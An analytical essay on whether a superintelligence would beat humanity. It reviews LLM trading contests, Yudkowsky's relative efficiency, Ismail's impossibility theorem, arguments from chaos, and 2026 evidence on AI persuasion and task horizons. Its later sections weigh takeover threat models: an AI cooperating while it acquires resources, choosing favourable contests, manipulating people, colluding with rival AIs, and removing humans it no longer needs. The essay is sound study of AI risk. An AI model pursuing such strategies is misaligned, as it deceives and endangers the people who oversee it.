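The results show that the typical manager doesn't beat the market, but a few might. If a manager beats the index by an average of 1 percentage point a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, it would take 100 years for this edge to reach two standard errors.

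### Language models as traders

Several recent contests let language models trade, but most rest on few independent bets.

| Market | Models and length | Main result | Independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptocurrencies, autumn 2025 | 6 models, 17 days | 2 gained, 4 lost | Very little, since the coins tend to move together |
| Several live markets, 2025 | 21 models, 50 days | Better chatbots weren't reliably better traders | One 50-day period |
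| Prediction markets, early 2026 | 6 models, 57 days | All lost money on Kalshi | Fewer than 700 bets, since the models saw the same markets |
| Chinese shares, data from 2024 | 9 models, one year | None beat the market | One strategy per model in a single year |

The research firm Nof1 ran the cryptocurrency contest, called Alpha Arena, and gave each model $10,000. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that Qwen gained 22.3% and GPT-5 lost more than 62%, though other outlets give slightly different losses. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* attributes much of the losses to trading costs, because the models traded too often and fees consumed small gains. Grok 4.20 won the next round with an average gain of 12% over two weeks (ForkLog, 2025). We can't tell from a few weeks of results whether either winner was skilled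 or lucky.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models people rated highly in conversation didn't necessarily trade better. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a two-month live test, changing the software around a model affected the results more than changing the model. One system did much better than holding Tesla shares, but the test covered only about 40 trading days.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to bet on real events such as elections and the weather. On the exchange Kalshi, the models made 2,916 trades and lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Buying and selling prices there often differ by 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has already lost 4% of its stake. These costs can't be the whole explanation, because the model that lost the most traded the least, and most of its bets were wrong. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%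 in early February and down 20% by 9 March, so a contest that ended a month earlier would have given a very different impression.

The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on another exchange, Polymarket, where they could choose from many more markets. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models chose better bets there or the prices were more favourable.

The most recent test, *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses much stronger models. Nine models developed strategies for Chinese shares using feedback from 2022 and 2023. Each then had to commit to one strategy, which the researchers tested on data from 2024, including trading costs and price impact. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, but no model earned more than an investor who held equal amounts of every share. This design prevents choosing a strategy after seeing the results, but one year is still too short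 to rule out a modest edge.

Tests in which models run a simulated business are easier to repeat. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine by ordering stock and setting prices. Each model had five runs. The best model averaged about $2,200, but its worst run ended below $500. Five runs are enough to show that the models were unreliable, but too few to rank models with similar averages. The simulation also had no rival business to copy a good idea or undercut a price, so it couldn't show how long an advantage would last.

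## Judging claims that a superintelligence would win everywhere

Today's models don't reliably beat a market, but a superintelligence would be much more capable. People who expect such a system to defeat humanity usually claim that humans couldn't find its mistakes. They seldom make the stronger claim that it would play perfectly.

### Relative efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls an agent relatively efficient if you can't predict its errors in some domain or improve on its choices there. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he divides this property into two parts:

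- Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. You can't tell in advance whether the agent's estimates are too high or too low.
- Instrumental efficiency concerns actions. Judged by the agent's own goals, its strategy does at least as well as the best one you can think of.

Neither part requires the agent to be right. A superintelligence couldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if you had a good reason to think its estimate was 10% too low, it could use the same reason to correct the estimate. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is epistemically efficient relative to everyone, even though the forecaster can't predict the next toss.

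Yudkowsky's main example of epistemic efficiency is the stock market. Hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's share price over the next month, because traders would already have used any method that worked. His example of instrumental efficiency is chess. If a strong program makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should assume they have missed something.

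Each analogy covers only part of the claim. Share prices reflect a wide range of facts about the world, but a market doesn't choose strategies, so nobody can use one to design a nuclear power plant. Chess programs choose strategies, but only in chess. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody has seen an instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains.

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the book's online supplement, presents a newer version of the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that "more advanced" doesn't mean "omniscient", and that efficiency is always relative to somebody. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to most players but not relative to Stockfish. The gap also has to be large, because you will still correctly spot some blunders by an opponent who is only somewhat better than you.

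A commenter on Arbital offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter assumes that it corrects every bias it knows about and predicts its remaining errors better than people can. If people could predict one of its errors, it could too, and would already have corrected it. The argument is valid, but it assumes that in every domain the system is better than people at finding its own errors, which is most of what needs proving.

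The ring attack on KataGo shows that a program can be much stronger than people overall and still choose worse moves than they would in some positions.

An efficient player can also lose. Stockfish usually lost to the amateur when it started without its queen. It was probably still efficient relative to the amateur, who couldn't have suggested better moves for it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people facing a hostile superintelligence would have no winning move, but that conclusion also requires a premise about how strong each side's starting position would be.

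Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion on Arbital that few arguments about superintelligence need a property as strong as efficiency. People usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and he sees no sudden change in a system's danger or economic value when it becomes smarter in every way. He thinks efficiency is enough to produce many of the effects people discuss but is necessary for almost none of them. KataGo's loss to a novice-level program supports his view.

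Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. He still finds it useful against people who predict that a very capable AI will overlook something obvious. This is a good use of the idea, because a safety plan shouldn't depend on the system missing something its designers thought of quickly.

### Limits that apply to both sides

Some critics of the claim that a superintelligence would win everywhere cite theorems that limit people as well, such as the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. A limit that applies to both sides doesn't help people compete against a superintelligence.

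Suppose two forecasters each make yes-or-no predictions about 100 events. Some of the events are unpredictable, and both forecasters get half of those right on average. The stronger forecaster gets 95% of the others right, and the weaker one gets 60%.

| Unpredictable events | Stronger forecaster's score | Weaker forecaster's score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| 20 | 86 | 58 | 28 |
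| 90 | 54.5 | 51 | 3.5 |

With 20 unpredictable events, nobody can expect to score above 90, but most of the gap between the stronger and weaker forecasters remains. The gap becomes small only if unpredictable events make up most of the contest, or if the weaker forecaster is already close to the best possible score, as competent adults are at tic-tac-toe. A critic who cites a theorem therefore has to show how much of the contest it covers and how close people already are to the best possible score.

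Some limits do protect the weaker side. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin holds any opponent to an average payoff of 0. A person with a laptop can encrypt a message, and most experts believe that, with a good method, even a much more capable opponent could not feasibly read it without the key. But the opponent may be able to get the secret another way, such as by stealing the key or persuading somebody to reveal it.

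### Ismail's impossibility theorem

The economist Mehmet Ismail has tried to prove a limit on the gap itself. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a human and a machine that play a two-player game of perfect information, swapping roles so that neither benefits from going first. One player outperforms the other if some strategy would give that player a higher average payoff than the opponent, however many times they repeat the contest. He makes four assumptions:

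1. The machine is superhuman. It outperforms the human in at least one game, and the human never outperforms it. In every game, there is also some human strategy against which the machine earns at least as much as people earn on average when they play each other.
2. The human has access to the machine's strategy.
3. The human is rational and plays a best response to that strategy.
4. The human is unpredictable, meaning free to choose a strategy other than the one the machine predicts.

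To show that these conflict, Ismail uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Here is a version with six steps:

| What happens | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 stops at step 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at step 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 1 stops at step 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Player 2 stops at step 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Player 1 stops at step 5 | 6 | 5 |
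| Player 2 stops at step 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

At step 6, player 2 earns 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so player 2 stops. Player 1 therefore does better by stopping at step 5. Repeating this reasoning back to the first step, which is called backward induction, shows that player 1 stops immediately and earns 2.

In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn more than they would by stopping at once. A machine that always stopped at once would earn less than people do, so a superhuman machine must continue at least some of the time. But the human knows the machine's strategy and can stop first. If the machine plans to stop at step 5, the human stops at step 4 and earns 6 to the machine's 3, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is superhuman.

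(Ismail's estimate of what people earn seems too high, because it counts steps of the game as if they were turns of a single player. With the correction, his argument needs a game of at least 12 steps instead of 6.)

The proof also claims that a best response always puts the human ahead. This is true if the machine has a fixed plan to continue past the first step, but it can fail if the machine randomises. Suppose the machine tosses a coin at each of its turns to decide whether to stop. Over two six-step games, one in each role, the human's best responses earn a total of 5.75 on average, while the machine earns 8.75. The human could finish ahead by always stopping at the first opportunity, with 4.5 to the machine's 2.5, but a rational human wouldn't do this because it earns less than 5.75. The human still outperforms the machine by Ismail's definition, which only requires that a strategy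 for finishing ahead exists.

King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) interprets the result to mean that only three of the four assumptions can be true together. Somebody who believes in superintelligence would probably drop the second, because a real opponent wouldn't normally reveal its strategy, and even a person with a copy of the program would have to work out what it would do. However, the KataGo attackers benefited greatly from practising against a frozen copy, so Ismail is right that access matters.

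The other assumptions about the human are also open to doubt. A machine might be able to predict people's choices or manipulate people into choices it can predict, and finding a best response to a known strategy may take too long.

One can also reject Ismail's definition of superhuman as earning more than the other player. In the journal version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, Ismail (2024) argues that an AI should count as general only if it is superhuman in games with shared gains as well as in zero-sum games. That requirement is reasonable, but his definition is a poor measure of success when both players can gain. A machine that earns 3 while the human earns 6 has done better, by its own goals, than one that stops immediately and earns 2.

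Ismail recommends restricting machines' access to some human data, so that people stay hard to predict, and giving selected researchers access to the machines. Both measures could help people even if the theorem doesn't apply.

### Chaos and long-range plans

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, argue that superior intelligence helps less with long-range strategy than with most other work. They accept that AI systems will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they expect the benefit of more intelligence to shrink as plans reach further into the future. They argue that real events involve so many people and so much that nobody can foresee that, beyond some point, even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

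They also argue that people would have AI tools of their own, so an AI with long-term goals would compete against humans assisted by AIs with short-term goals. A short-term goal in their sense is a piece of work that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a computer program. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

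Training is another reason for their doubt. If a system learns only from the final result of a long series of steps, most attempts may fail before they teach it anything useful. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts would reach the end, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step attempts would. Games like chess let a program return to a position and try again, which is rarely possible in the real world.

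As evidence that strategy depends less on intelligence, Barak and Edelman use scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
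| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, we would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. Instead, the heads of large companies score slightly below lawyers and earn over three times as much.

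But these averages only show who gets each job, so they don't measure how much extra ability would help. Suppose success as a chief executive depended equally on four unrelated traits, one of them cognitive ability. People three standard deviations above average on the four traits combined would average only 1.5 above on each one, even though more of any trait would help. The chief executives' scores also rise with company size, which suggests that ability matters more at larger companies, or at least that those companies look for it. A comparison among Swedish men is also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

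Barak and Edelman's point about AI tools is stronger, but chess gives a reason for caution. They mention in a footnote that teams of humans and programs regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. People with AI tools may therefore keep up with AI alone only for a time, unless they still contribute something the tools lack.

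Heninger and Johnson (2023) develop the argument from chaos further in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Their example is weather forecasts, which do worse than guesses based on the usual climate when made more than about ten days ahead.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is about 1,000 times its starting size. Such a forecast is useful for about ten days. Measuring everything 1,000 times more precisely adds only another ten days. Better instruments and more computing therefore bring sharply diminishing returns, although a side that can forecast 20 days ahead still has a real advantage over one that can forecast only ten.

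Heninger and Johnson add that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If this makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos affects the brain as a whole. They also accept that many tasks could be done much better than humans do them, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not.

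The main reply to their argument, in comments on the post, is that a capable agent doesn't have to predict everything. A good pinball player can't foresee the ball's path through a whole game, but can keep it where the flippers can control it. People likewise build houses that withstand weather they can't predict.

Steering a system can be much easier than predicting it. Suppose an object's distance from its intended path doubles every second. If it starts one millimetre off, it will be about a kilometre off after 20 seconds. But a controller that moves it back to within one millimetre every second keeps it within two millimetres of the path.

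Steering a chaotic system requires staying in contact with it and correcting it quickly enough. Another commenter points out that opponents can steer too, and may cancel an intervention by reacting faster, even if they are less intelligent. They can also base some choices on random numbers that the stronger side can't predict. So chaos is a good argument against a superintelligence winning with a detailed plan that it fixes years ahead and never revises, but a weak argument against one that keeps adjusting, unless people can cut off its access to the system.

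According to another comment, an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart people, each working at 100 times human speed, would still be unable to predict next month's weather, but it would be far more capable than humanity.

### When the players can choose the contest

Unlike chess players, both sides in a real conflict can bring in outside resources, find allies, change the rules and decide where to compete.

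A superintelligence doesn't have to be better at everything to be dangerous if it can choose where to compete. Suppose there are five possible contests, and it would win them with probabilities of 50%, 50%, 52%, 55% and 95%. Its chance of winning is 95% if it chooses the contest, but only 50% if people do. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argues similarly that an AI would need only one long-range plan that worked. But people can also choose, and they may choose first, when they decide what AI to build and what it can control.

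Yudkowsky and Soares use odds chess to illustrate the advantage intelligence gives: Carlsen could give up a rook and probably still beat you. The experiments with Leela support their point, but they also show that skill can make up for only a limited handicap, and that the limit depends on how long the humans have to think. In a real conflict, an AI that started with few resources could also reduce its handicap before the fighting began, by cooperating while it acquired more. People who noticed this would have a reason to act early.

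In 2025 Yudkowsky also published a parable about chess. Mr. Humman, a small-town player, believes he belongs to a "top tier" within which nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master rated about 2400, which by the Elo formula would require a rating of about 2330. He loses badly, blames luck, and offers to help the master as a teammate. Later he uses the same reasoning to argue that nothing could be much smarter than a human, and at the end of the story he is killed by tiny robots.

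The story is a good answer to the argument that no system could be better than humans in general because intelligence has many dimensions. A master can be better than an amateur at nearly every part of chess, even if the two have different strengths. If the master has weaknesses, the amateur may be unable to find them. One reader correctly objected that whether a move is good can depend on the opponent, so players may beat each other in cycles. But cycles among strong players wouldn't give Mr. Humman a good chance against any of them.

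The parable is less useful for judging who would win a war, because chess gives both sides equal forces and the better player nearly always wins. It does raise the important question of whether a far more capable party would still trade with a weaker one. Mr. Humman thinks the law of comparative advantage guarantees him a job, since two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Another character replies that the guarantee fails if dealing with the weaker party takes more time or resources than its help is worth. For example, the master would need longer to explain a chess problem to Mr. Humman than to solve it alone.

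Thompson (2026) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He considers an AI that doesn't care about people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Suppose the AI gains 5 by buying, gains 8 by stealing if nobody responds, and loses 3 if it steals and is punished. If people lose less by punishing a theft than by accepting it, they will punish it, so the AI does better by buying.

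Thompson then makes the people weaker in stages. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the first AI has a reason to take less so that they stay. If they can't leave either, a patient AI still has a reason to keep them productive. Suppose they produce 100 units a year. Taking everything once yields 100 and ends production, while taking 40 a year yields 120 after three years. Even an AI with no lasting interest in them can't steal goods that don't yet exist, so if people threaten to produce only what they need to survive, it may do better to pay them in advance.

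Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. This seems too optimistic, because an AI's patience protects people only if they are worth keeping. If the AI could use the same land and energy to produce 150 units a year without them, a patient AI would have more reason to remove them than a short-sighted one. Rival AIs might also cooperate against people, as two players in the three-player coin game can cooperate against the third.

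### Evidence from 2026

Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, so we can now compare some of their expectations with results. The forecasting results fit their view best, since language models failed to beat the market in the tests on Kalshi and on Chinese shares. But a market combines the knowledge of many people, and trading has fees, so a model that loses to the market might still forecast better than almost any individual.

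Persuasion fits this pattern less well. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulating people, and gave the example of trying to talk a child out of a toy. Early comparisons with skilled humans were close. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. It won 51.2% and ranked sixth of 21 participants.

Newer systems do better. In a June preprint covered by the newsletter Import AI (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford found that leading models were more persuasive in conversation than the best human experts they could recruit. They add that "training humans does not appear to close that gap". In one test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

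This is strong evidence that AI now has a relative advantage in this kind of persuasion, though other researchers still need to confirm it. It doesn't show that AI can persuade anyone of anything. If a canvasser convinced 3 people in 100 and an AI convinced 9, the AI would be three times as effective, but 91 people would still refuse. It is also much easier to persuade people to give to a well-known charity than to act against their own interests. A low success rate might be enough for an AI that needed a few helpers among millions of people, but it would be a problem for one that needed a particular guard to open a door.

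We also know more about why AI persuades. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments with 19 models and over 76,000 participants that tested what makes political conversations persuasive. Research like this could help people build defences against AI persuasion, but also more persuasive systems.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how well models do long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. This result is evidence against the view that models would fail at tasks with many steps, which some readers may have taken from Barak and Edelman's argument about training.

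However, METR's tasks are mostly software work with checkable results. Barak and Edelman would call such work short-term even if it took a month. The tasks also have no opponent who adapts. A 50% success rate may be enough when failure does little harm and the model can try again, but not for a plan where a single failure would expose the AI.

The closest thing to a test of their main claim would be the contest in their own example, between a firm run by people with AI tools and a firm run entirely by AI. An informative test would need many pairs of firms and several years, and the models would be out of date by the time it finished.
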